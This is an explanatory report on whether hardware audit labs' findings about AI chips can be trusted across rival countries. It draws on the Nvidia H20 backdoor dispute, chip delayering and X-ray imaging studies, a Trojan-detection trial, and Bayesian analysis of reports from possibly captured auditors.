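# Can trust in verification findings be established across countries? Hardware audit labs, mutual recognition and the auditor's own reliability

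## What does a hardware audit lab report, and why would another country doubt it?

A hardware audit lab examines chips or devices and reports whether they match a stated design, performance or set of functions. The lab may belong to a government, a chipmaker or a commercial testing firm. Its staff take measurements, such as photographs of a chip's circuits or timings of its calculations, and draw a conclusion, called the finding. A finding might be that a chip is the model named on its label, or that it runs slower than the legal limit. The inspected party is the state or company whose hardware the lab examines, and the relying party is the government that must decide whether to act on the finding. When they are all in one country, the courts, the regulators and the lab's need for repeat business give the relying party some reason to believe the finding. Between rival states those reasons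 may disappear, because the relying party may suspect the lab, its equipment or the government that hosts it.

### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the American chip designer Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's normal security controls. Nvidia had developed the H20 to comply with US limits on exports of AI chips to China. The US government still blocked its sale there in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July, about two weeks before the summons, according to Tang (2025), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*.

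The regulator gave its reasons in a short statement, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated in *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The regulator said that US lawmakers had called for tracking and location features on exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It inferred a risk from these two points and did not claim to have opened or tested an H20. It asked Nvidia for explanations and for what China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) rendered as "relevant proof materials".

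Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. In a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that built-in kill switches would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip through which the US National Security Agency tried to keep access for the government and in which researchers found basic flaws. These are reasons for a sensible company not to install a backdoor, so they are some evidence about Nvidia's motives, but they are no evidence about the H20's circuitry. Nvidia also commended "independent validation" as part of good security practice, but it named no laboratory that had validated the H20.

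The Chinese side was no more specific about what would satisfy it. Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust* reported that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had demanded "convincing security proofs" in a commentary. Later in August a state-media account, Yuyuan Tantian, claimed that a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown, according to The Express Tribune's *Nvidia H20 chips 'unsafe for China', says Chinese state media*. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), citing unnamed sources, reported that by 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The press reports of these exchanges contain assertions and denials but no laboratory findings.

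Every choice of laboratory to check the H20 for a backdoor had drawbacks. Nvidia's engineers know the design best, but Nvidia was the company under inspection. An American lab, public or private, would have faced the same suspicion that led to the summons, since the backdoor Beijing feared was one that Washington might want. A Chinese lab would have had the easiest access, because Chinese buyers already held H20s and could have supplied as many as it needed for destructive testing. But if it had reported a backdoor, the finding would have carried little weight abroad, because it would have served existing Chinese policy. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned of backdoors in foreign chips and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. For the same reason, a Chinese lab that cleared the chip would have been much more persuasive. A lab in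 a third country would have faced less suspicion, but it would still have needed Nvidia's design files to know which circuits belonged in the chip, and assurance from someone that the H20s it tested were like those sold in China.

China has a procedure that could have produced an official answer. In March 2023 the same regulator opened a cybersecurity review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, and seven weeks later ruled that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products. The H20 summons was a lesser step than such a review, as Geopolitechs pointed out. Even a full review probably would not have persuaded anyone outside China. The Micron ruling led to negotiations between senior American politicians and the Chinese government, which suggests that it was treated as a trade measure rather than as a credible test result.

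In November 2026 Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, said that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the company could build the location tracking required by the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If Foster's account is right, the Chinese regulator had a point about Nvidia's capabilities, but that does not show that any H20 contained such a function. Meanwhile, the commercial stakes have shrunk, because by mid-November 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China even where it had US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

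### What a lab can check

The H20 dispute was about a claim that is unusually hard to test. A chip's identity is easier to check. Sellers relabel chips, and a smuggler may ship a controlled model under the name of a permitted one. To detect this, a lab compares the chip with a genuine specimen, and one clear mismatch is enough to show that the label is false.

Performance matters because US export rules sort AI chips largely by speed. The main measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. A lab can run standard calculations and report whether the chip is above or below the threshold. US rules already make testing by an outside laboratory a condition of selling the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip, to China. The test shows that the chip can run at least as fast as the measured speed, but a benchmark alone cannot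 show whether the maker has slowed the chip with a setting that a buyer could later undo.

Firmware is the software stored in a device that starts it up and controls its basic operation. To check it, the lab reads out the stored code and compares it with a version the maker submitted in advance. Installing an update makes the finding obsolete, so the relying party also needs a way to know which version the device is running after the audit.

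A lab may also be asked to show that a chip has no hidden functions, which is what Beijing wanted Nvidia to prove. A single example is enough to prove that a chip contains a hardware Trojan, meaning a hidden malicious change to its circuitry, but proving that it contains none would require the lab to account for every circuit in a device with tens of billions of transistors. An honest lab therefore reports only that it examined these samples by these methods and found nothing. How close that comes to proof of absence depends on the methods, which range from monitoring a running chip's power consumption to stripping the chip down and photographing it layer by layer.

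Two governments could also disagree about whether a lab had found a backdoor, even if they accepted all its measurements. In its blog post, NVIDIA distinguished backdoors from optional software that the user controls, such as "find my phone" features. A tracking feature that US law required and the maker openly disclosed would not be hidden either, but it would be unlikely to reassure a Chinese ministry. The governments would have to agree beforehand on which functions count as backdoors.

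### Why governments want these answers

Export controls are the most immediate reason. The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, and the H200 is the best chip that Chinese buyers may purchase under licence, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Enforcement is now a large undertaking. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power, and six affiliates on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China (Stanciuc, *US blacklists Megaspeed*, 2026). The same month, the department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia and certain other countries to identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*,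 2026).

A lab can supply only part of the information such rules need. It can establish which model a chip is and perhaps whether somebody has altered it, but not who has rented it. The Chip Security Act would address another part, the chip's location, through inspections of facilities, attestations by companies or signals from the chip itself. Such signals would revive the H20 dispute in a new form, because a government whose companies bought the chips would want to know what else the signalling circuit could do.

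A larger reason is still hypothetical. Developers train the most capable AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count, so proposals for international limits on AI tend to start from hardware. Suppose two governments agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Each would need to know how many chips the other had and how fast they were, and might also want monitoring devices installed beside them. The government hosting a device would want proof that it was not being used to spy, and the government relying on its readings would want proof that the host had not tampered with it. These are all claims about hardware, and each government would be the inspected party for some and the relying party for others.

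Washington and Beijing are some way from an agreement of that kind. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). They did agree to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House describes the dialogue as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and its fact sheet does not define "incident" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

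Bessent gave a fuller agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the two sides would share methods of testing AI models and create a direct line for alerts about serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) included no such pledge in its summary of Xi's remarks on AI, which concerned security risks and human control in general. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue that month.

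Verification is not among the topics the two governments have announced. The closest is sharing methods for testing models, but a government can explain how it tests without letting anyone check its results. The military pledge is even harder to connect to a lab's work, because examining a chip cannot show whether an officer approved a strike. There is also resistance in principle. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the September summit that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which would presumably rule out an inspectorate with powers over American data centres. Researchers outside government have taken verification further, including the Safe AI Forum in a November 2026 paper.

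### Four ways a finding can be wrong

A relying party may receive a report that a batch of chips contains no hidden functions and not believe it. It could be doubting any of four things, and the report's wording would be the same in each case.

The lab may be incompetent. Its staff might misread an image or run a benchmark with the wrong settings, then report the wrong result in good faith. Such mistakes can clear bad chips or condemn good ones. The usual defences are accreditation, in which an outside body formally judges a laboratory competent to do named tests, and proficiency testing, in which laboratories analyse samples whose true content the organiser knows. Anyone abroad who relies on the findings still has to ask how much even a skilled lab can learn from a chip, and why they should accept a certificate of competence issued by another country's accreditation body.

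A captured auditor is a different problem, because it reports what an interested party wants, regardless of what it measured. The inspected party may control it by paying its fee, or the host government may have the legal power to order it to lie. Skill makes this problem worse, since a capable lab can write a more convincing false report. The relying party needs to decide how much weight to give a finding when it doubts the auditor's honesty, and which rules for paying, appointing and punishing auditors would reduce that doubt.

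A competent and honest lab can also examine the wrong object. The inspected party may hand over a clean chip and keep the altered ones in its data centre. Conversely, if a Chinese agency had wanted to discredit the H20, it could have doctored a chip before sending it to a neutral lab. Protection against this depends on who chooses the item and on the chain of custody, the record and seals showing that the item tested is the item collected. International inspectorates have long had to bring samples out of countries that might prefer to swap them, so their practice is the natural place to look for safeguards.

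Finally, someone may have compromised the instruments. If an electron microscope's software omits one region from every image, even an honest analyst will miss whatever is there. Rivals find this problem especially hard to resolve because each has reason to fear the other's equipment. A government that relies on the host's instruments may receive faked readings, and a host that admits foreign instruments may lose secrets through them. They would need an instrument that both could inspect and neither could secretly alter.

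A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. A split sample, which is divided among several laboratories that work separately, is a good way to expose a lab that is incompetent or captured, as long as the others do not share its weakness and are not paid by the same party. But if the inspected party made its substitution before the sample was divided, or if the labs all bought the same compromised software, they will all reach the same wrong result. Unlike a flask of liquid, a chip cannot be divided into equivalent portions, because they would not each contain the whole circuit. The labs would have to take separate chips from one batch and assume that they are identical, and a suspicious government may not accept that assumption.

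## How much can a laboratory learn by examining a chip?

A lab can take a chip apart and photograph its circuits. Semiconductor companies already do this to find out why chips fail and to gather evidence for intellectual property disputes. In an audit, the method is good at showing whether a factory followed a design, but much weaker at showing that the design itself is harmless. It also destroys the chip, so the lab cannot hand it over to anyone who doubts the finding.

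### Taking a chip apart

Staff begin by choosing which chips to sacrifice. They often need more than one, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of two decades of research on hardware reverse engineering (working out a design from the finished product). The first step is often to cut one chip straight through to see its layers from the side. The cut reveals the materials, the dimensions and the generation of manufacturing technology, which staff need to know to plan the rest of the work, according to *CRESS* (2026), a paper on how vulnerable chips are to reverse engineering.

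On the next specimen they remove the package, usually plastic, metal or ceramic, to reach the die, the small piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The transistors lie at the bottom of the die, and the metal layers of wiring are stacked above them. Delayering means removing these layers one by one, using chemical and mechanical methods. Removing each layer evenly is difficult. *Homogenous Delayering*, a presentation from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the thickness of a layer as some tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while the chip is several millimetres across. A slight tilt can therefore expose one layer at one edge of the chip and a different layer at the other.

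After removing each layer, the staff photograph the surface with a scanning electron microscope, which forms an image by sweeping a beam of electrons across it. Each image covers only a small area, so software stitches the images together into a map of the layer and then aligns the maps on top of one another.

If the lab has the layout, the detailed drawing the factory used to make the chip, it can lay the images over the drawing and look for differences. Without the layout, it has to work out the circuit from the images. Software marks every wire, transistor and vertical connection, then traces how they connect to produce a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them. Analysts can then check whether the circuit does what the designer described.

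Recovering a circuit from photographs leaves little room for error. If a speck of dirt seems to join two wires, the netlist will join them too. *SAMSEM* (2026) describes an attempt to mark wires more reliably by adapting a general image-recognition model from Meta, using microscope pictures of 14 chips. The aim was a tool that works on unfamiliar chips without retraining. *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (August 2026) still lists accurate marking as an unsolved difficulty, because image quality varies and the structures are complex.

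### A trial with 40 hidden changes

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well a lab can find small differences between a chip and its layout. They used four chips that Moos had designed, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre manufacturing generations. A smaller number means a denser chip. Nobody could add a Trojan to a finished chip, so the "red team" altered the design files instead. Either change gives the analyst a chip that doesn't match its layout.

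The red team made ten changes for each chip, at random positions. Four simulated adding a logic cell, a small standard block that performs one logical operation, and six simulated replacing one cell with another. The blue team did not know what the changes were or where to look. It ground and etched away the silicon from underneath, photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are, and used software to compare each cell with the drawing.

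| Chip generation | Cells examined | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging and computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | about 36 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | about 26 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | about 58 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | about 40 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes, and all three misses were on the densest chip, the 28 nm one. According to Ruhr University Bochum's press release on the study, *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells on that chip, and the team had not worked in a clean room. Better equipment might have helped.

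The false alarms are few compared with the 3.4 million cells, but anyone who relies on the lab has to trust how it separates them from real changes. On the 28 nm chip, the software flagged 367 cells, of which only seven were real changes. A person has to look at each flagged image and decide whether it shows dirt or a different circuit. A captured auditor could dismiss a Trojan as dirt or report dirt as a Trojan, and a relying party that received only the finding could not tell.

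Three years later, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, applied a better method of comparison to the same images and found all the changes, with fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. The original images therefore contained evidence of the three missed changes, which is a good reason for a lab to keep its raw images and share them where it can. Dorschel and colleagues also warn that microscopy may not detect some alterations.

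### Finer circuits and X-rays

The most advanced chips are much denser than any in the trial. *ZTEE*, an essay on trustworthy chip supply chains from the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, puts the state of the art at about 2 nanometres. That figure is a label rather than a measurement, since neighbouring wires on such a chip are about 20 nanometres apart, but smaller features do make Trojans harder to find, according to the essay. Techniques for taking chips apart have partly kept up. The Fraunhofer presentation covers technologies down to 7 nanometres, which is evidence that a lab can delayer such a chip, but not of how many hidden changes it would find.

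The size of AI chips is as much of a problem as their density. The blue team needed about 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of its 28 nm chip. The largest AI chips measure roughly 800 square millimetres, so at that pace one microscope would need more than three years for a single layer. A well-funded lab would have faster microscopes and more of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, also suggests taking several copies of a chip, stripping each down to a different layer and photographing them all at once. This saves time but requires more chips, and modern chips can have up to 100 layers. It also relies on the copies being identical.

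X-rays can show the inside of a chip without removing its layers, because they travel much further through the material than electrons do. In 2024 researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland and their partners imaged part of a commercial 7 nm chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, a world record. They used ptychography, in which the sample moves through an X-ray beam in tiny overlapping steps and a computer reconstructs the image from the patterns of scattered rays.

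That is fine enough to show the smallest wires, but the researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres across, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*. Collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgrade to the X-ray source could in theory reduce to one, according to Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024). A related technique works on flat pieces of chip without isolating such a tiny sample. In an earlier demonstration, researchers at the institute used it to image a 16 nm chip at a resolution of 18.9 nanometres, but they needed two days to cover a circle 40 micrometres wide. An AI chip of 800 square millimetres has more than 600,000 times that area. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues accept that these methods are still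 too slow for large-scale inspection, and they are working on ways to collect less data per chip.

The Swiss work also depends on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. A relying party without one would have to trust another country's facility. Smaller X-ray machines fit in an ordinary lab but can image much less. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (Fonseca, Levine and colleagues, 2026) describes work, done mostly at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that used one to image a tiny region of a 130 nm chip. A new detector cut the time from about 240 hours to just over ten, and the team calculated that two hours would have been enough. But the resolution was 75 to 80 nanometres, far too coarse for the wiring of a modern AI chip, and they had first thinned the chip to six layers. By their account, the industry has no great option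 for fast, non-destructive imaging in its own labs at resolutions below 500 nanometres. For now, a lab has to destroy an AI chip to examine all of it in detail.

### When the designer is under suspicion

Puschner and colleagues assumed that the original layout was free of backdoors and that the threat came from manufacturing or transport. Their method suits a company checking a factory it has hired, but it would not have settled the H20 dispute, in which Beijing suspected the designer. If Nvidia had drawn a backdoor into the layout, a faithful chip would contain it too, and comparing the two would show no difference. Comparing H20s with one another would not help either, because they would all have the same backdoor.

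Baker and colleagues consider this harder case, in which a government distrusts both the designer and the manufacturer. They describe four steps for each part of a computing system, from its software down to its chips: disclose the design, authenticate it, test it for vulnerabilities, and patch or otherwise deal with any vulnerabilities.

Flashbots explains that even a willing designer may not be free to publish a chip's layout, because the factory's confidentiality agreements often cover it and other companies own some of the circuit blocks. The inspected party could show the files to the lab alone, but the relying party would then have to trust the lab's account of what they contain. Baker and colleagues suggest that disclosure may harm designers less than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip designs.

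Authentication means proving that the disclosed files describe the real chip. The lab has to check that the manufactured chip matches the layout, and then that the layout matches the netlist. For the second check, it can extract the circuit from the layout, or rerun the design software and see whether it produces the same result. Rerunning the software is difficult because it may give slightly different results each time, and a single modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Firmware may also need physical examination, since malicious firmware can misreport its own contents. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that a lab may have to delayer and photograph the memory that holds the first start-up code.

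An authentic design still has to be tested, for example through attacks by outside experts or formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a design has a stated property. Such proofs work best on small designs, so Baker and colleagues suggest concentrating on narrow components such as the security module that stores a chip's secret keys. The lab would also have to confirm that the module is not a decoy and that the rest of the chip uses it. These checks might be enough for an agreement that depends only on the module, but they would not satisfy a government that fears a kill switch elsewhere in the chip.

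In *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification*, Hasan, Hasan and colleagues (2026) used AI language models to plan tests of one module in an open-source Nvidia accelerator design, then ran the tests in simulation. The module accepted all 31 requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and passed 30 of them on to working parts of the chip. Hasan and colleagues do not call this a backdoor, because the module may rely on protection elsewhere in the system.

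A chip may use a secret key to prove its identity, and Flashbots warns that a manufacturer who puts the key into the chip can keep a copy. Examining the chip under a microscope would not reveal this, because keeping a copy leaves no physical trace on the chip.

The last step, patching, is also harder for hardware than for software, because a company generally cannot rewire a finished chip. If the lab finds a serious flaw, the owner may have to stop using the chip, cancel its keys or rely on another verification method. Baker and colleagues class delayering and circuit checking among the more ambitious measures, and expect the whole process to be slow and expensive.

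Performance claims are easier to check. Baker and colleagues propose examining the circuits to count the operations a chip can do in each clock cycle, and measuring the clock speed separately. This could reveal capacity that a benchmark misses because the maker has disabled part of the chip. The lab would look for calculating units, which are large and repetitive, and would not have to prove that every other circuit was harmless.

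### How many chips to examine

Because the lab destroys what it examines, it can test only a sample. Suppose that a fraction *q* of a large batch is altered, and that an examination catches an altered chip with probability *d*. A randomly chosen chip then leads to a detection with probability *qd* and to no detection with probability 1 − *qd*. If the lab examines *n* chips and its misses are independent, the chance that it detects nothing is (1 − *qd*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one detection, that number has to be 0.05. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

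n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − qd)

If 1% of the batch is altered and the examination detects every altered chip, *qd* is 0.01 and the lab must examine 299 chips. If the examination detects only 90% of altered chips, *qd* falls to 0.009 and the lab must examine 332. The share of altered chips affects the sample size much more. If only one chip in a thousand is altered, the lab must examine 2,995 even with perfect detection.

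If 1% of a batch had been altered, a sample of 299 chips would include an altered chip 95% of the time. A clean result from that sample does not mean that the batch has a 95% chance of being clean. Examining the sample would destroy all 299 chips and, at 36 hours each, occupy a microscope for about 15 months. Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours for just a small part of one layer.

The value of *d* is hard to know. On the 28 nm chip, the blue team caught half of the six replaced cells. If the lab caught altered chips at the same rate, *d* would be 50% and the lab would need to examine 598 chips. But six replacements are too few to estimate a rate with any confidence, and the newer method caught all six.

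The formula also treats each miss as independent of the others, such as one caused by a hair lying across the altered row of cells. But some misses share a cause. Suppose ten kinds of alteration are equally common, and a lab catches 90% of altered chips because it always recognises nine kinds and never recognises the tenth. Examining more chips would not reveal the tenth kind.

By contrast, a backdoor added at the design stage or at the factory can end up in every chip of a production run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the more serious threat from a hostile state. If every chip has the backdoor, *q* is 1, and a thorough examination of one or two chips is worth more than a quick look at hundreds. A lab that does not know which threat it faces has to divide its effort between examining a few chips thoroughly and checking many quickly.

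A laboratory can test chips in stages. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes measuring the power consumption of every device, which is quick and does no damage, and studying only the suspicious ones more closely. The few that still look wrong would go to X-ray imaging or delayering. However, the paper's examples are small control chips in drones, and the method may work less well on AI chips, which are more complicated.

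*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways an attacker could interfere with a chip between design and manufacture, compares the available defences and concludes that none is sufficient alone. For example, inspectors cannot determine the intentions behind a design by examining the chip under a microscope, or discover what the factory changed afterwards by reviewing the design. The paper recommends combining several defences and reserving the strictest for the chips whose compromise would do the most harm. A government might accept light screening for ordinary processors but insist on delayering for the chips in a monitoring device.

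Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral third-party authorities to do the checking, along with ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. They want these arrangements to work across jurisdictions, even between geopolitical competitors. A neutral authority could see files that Nvidia would never give to a Chinese ministry. But both governments would have to believe it was neutral, and its technical results alone could not show that.

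### A test that destroys its evidence

A neutral authority would also have trouble proving its findings. After delayering a chip, it has photographs and perhaps some fragments, which are hard to tie to the chip that arrived at the lab. The maker could dispute a report of a Trojan, or a suspicious government a report of none, by claiming that the photographs show a different chip.

Participants in a workshop on this problem asked whether a lab could stop halfway through dismantling a chip and keep the remains as evidence (*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*). However, a half-dismantled chip can no longer use its secret key to prove its identity. The participants discussed marking the hardware, selecting chips at random and dissecting them in public, but did not produce a complete protocol.

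A second lab could instead examine another chip from the same batch. This works if the whole production run has the same backdoor, because any chip will show it, but it works badly if the alteration is rare. Suppose one chip in a hundred is altered and the first lab honestly reports that it has found one. A second lab with perfect methods could examine 100 more and have a 37% chance of finding nothing. The inspected party could then present the 100 clean chips as proof that the first lab had lied, and the only chip known to have been altered would no longer exist.

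## How far should a finding move a government that distrusts the auditor?

A government can learn something from a lab's report without fully trusting the lab. It can estimate how likely the lab is to be dishonest and work out how much the report should change its mind. This estimate is a judgement, and two governments may reach very different ones for the same lab. The calculation still shows which improvements to an audit would reassure a suspicious government and which would make little difference.

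Suppose a state has promised not to put hidden functions in a batch of chips, and the relying party thinks there is a 30% chance the state has broken that promise. A lab examines the chips and reports that they are clean.

### The weight of a clean report

Let *c* be the chance that the lab is captured and reports "clean" whatever it measures. Let *d* be the chance that an honest lab detects a violation if there is one, and *f* the chance that it reports a violation in a clean batch. In this example *c* is 0.2, *d* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.01. All three apply to the whole audit, not the examination of one chip.

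If the batch is clean, a clean report can come from a captured lab, with probability *c*, or from an honest lab that raises no false alarm, with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *f*). If the batch is altered, it can come from a captured lab, again with probability *c*, or from an honest lab that misses the alteration, with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *d*). The weight of a clean report is the ratio of the two totals:

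weight = [c + (1 − c)(1 − f)] / [c + (1 − c)(1 − d)]

The weight of a clean report here is 0.992 / 0.24, or about 4.1, so the report is about four times as likely if the batch is clean as if it contains a violation. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the relying party divides its odds of a violation by this weight. A 30% suspicion means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Dividing by 4.1 gives odds of 0.10, a probability of about 9%. If capture were impossible, the weight would be 19.8 and the suspicion would fall to about 2%.

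Better instruments cannot close most of that gap. The top of the fraction is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the bottom is at least *c*, so the weight is at most 1/*c*. When *c* is 0.2, the maximum weight is 5, and even a lab that made no errors would leave a suspicion of 7.9%.

| Chance of capture | Weight of a clean report | Ceiling (1/*c*) | Suspicion after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
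| 0 | 19.8 | none | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10.2 | 20 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 4.1 | 5 | 9.4% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 | 18.4% |

The same limit applies to witnesses in court. *A defense of Columbo* (D'Agostini, 2010) defines a witness's "lie factor" as the probability that the witness would report evidence that did not exist, divided by the probability that the witness would report it if it did. Testimony cannot multiply the odds of guilt by more than one divided by the lie factor, however strong the evidence would be if the court saw it directly. In one of the paper's examples, the lie factor is one in a thousand, so evidence that would otherwise multiply the odds by a million can multiply them by only about a thousand. The lie factor of a clean report from the lab is *c*.

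The formula uses the same chance of capture, *c*, for guilty and innocent states. This favors the lab, because a state with something to hide has more reason to bribe or threaten an auditor. If the chance of capture is 40% when there is a violation and 5% when there is not, a clean report lowers suspicion only to about 16%. The ceiling on how much a clean report can reassure then depends on the 40%. A relying party should therefore ask how likely the lab is to lie when chips have been altered, rather than how often it lies in general.

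Whether 9% is low enough depends on the stakes. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) treats the decision to accuse a treaty partner as a comparison of four outcomes: accusing or staying silent, when the partner is guilty or innocent. If ignoring a real violation would be ten times as bad as making a wrongful accusation, the government should act whenever its suspicion is above one in eleven, or 9.1%. The clean report in the example would leave its suspicion just above that threshold.

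### A second laboratory

The relying party could ask another lab with the same *c*, *d* and *f* to examine chips from the same batch. If that lab also reports "clean" and the two labs are independent, their weights multiply to about 17, and suspicion falls to 2.4%. Independence here means that each source responds to the item it is reporting on and is not affected by what the others report, as *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* states for information sources in general.

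Now suppose that anyone able to capture one lab would capture both, perhaps because the same ministry funds them. Their honest errors are still independent, so the weight is:

[0.2 + 0.8 × 0.99²] / [0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05²] ≈ 4.9

Suspicion falls only to about 8%. The second lab protects against an honest miss by the first, which was already unlikely, but not against capture. If the second lab is captured in half the cases where the first is, suspicion falls to 4.6%.

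Adding an independent second lab can reduce suspicion more than perfecting the first lab's instruments, even if the second lab is much less accurate. If the second lab misses 30% of violations and raises false alarms over 5% of clean batches, but its 20% risk of capture is independent of the first lab's, two clean reports would bring suspicion down to 4.5%. Perfect instruments at the first lab would bring it down only to 7.9%. Perfect instruments help more if capture is very unlikely. At a 1% risk for each lab, which would be optimistic between rival governments, they would leave a suspicion of 0.4%, compared with 0.8% for adding the second lab.

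Adding more labs that share a risk of capture can even increase suspicion. Honest labs sometimes raise false alarms, so a long run of clean reports starts to suggest that someone controls all the labs. In the example, suspicion stays at about 8% with three such labs and then begins to rise. After 100 unanimous clean reports, it would be back at 15%.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found a stronger version of this effect in police line-ups. It took error rates from experiments in which honest witnesses failed to identify the culprit 48% of the time, and added a small chance that the line-up was biased enough that nearly every witness would choose the suspect. If one line-up in a hundred is biased and guilt and innocence start out equally likely, no number of unanimous witnesses can establish guilt with 95% certainty. If only one in ten thousand is biased,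 ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three. The effect is strong because honest witnesses often disagree. It would matter for chip audits if honest labs often disagreed too, as they might over a dense chip that is hard to photograph.

### Why an adverse finding is different

A lab captured to hide violations never reports one, so a lab that does report one must be honest, and *c* drops out of the calculation. The weight of the report is then *d*/*f*, or 95, which raises suspicion from 30% to 98%, just as it would if the relying party trusted the lab completely. For the same reason, a Chinese lab that cleared the H20 would have been very persuasive.

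Some auditors may have the opposite motive. An accuser could capture a lab and have it report violations that do not exist. If *g* is the chance of this, and nobody is trying to hide a violation, the weight of an adverse report is [*g* + (1 − *g*)*d*] / [*g* + (1 − *g*)*f*], which cannot exceed 1/*g*. With *g* at 0.2, an adverse report raises suspicion to 66% instead of 98%.

The formulas treat the two kinds of capture symmetrically because they count only the lab's verdict. But a lab that reports a Trojan can also provide its location, photographs of the circuit and a description of the signal that activates it. Other labs can then look at the same place in other chips from the batch. If they find the same circuit, the relying party no longer needs to believe the first lab. A lab that invented a finding would have to forge evidence that survives this check, or doctor the chips themselves.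 The check works poorly if only a few chips in the batch were altered.

A clean report is a claim about everything the lab examined, so nobody can confirm it by checking a single location. Its reliability depends on the lab's care as well as its honesty. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof: a state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, but may need a great deal of evidence to show that it lacks one. It notes that inspectors make this easier by starting from what a state has declared and accounting for as much of a finite resource as possible. A chip lab could account for the chip's area in a similar way. The more of that area it can match to circuits whose purpose the designer has explained, the less room there is for anything else.

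Adverse findings also vary in strength when everyone is honest, because the lab must decide how odd a circuit has to look before calling it a Trojan. Fingerprint examiners face the same choice. According to *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, examiners in one study set their threshold so high that a reported match was about 500 times as likely for prints from the same finger as for prints from different ones. Lowering the threshold by a quarter of a standard deviation would halve that figure. A party accused on the basis of a microscope image would have good reason to ask where the lab had set its threshold, and whether the lab had moved it after learning whose chips they were.

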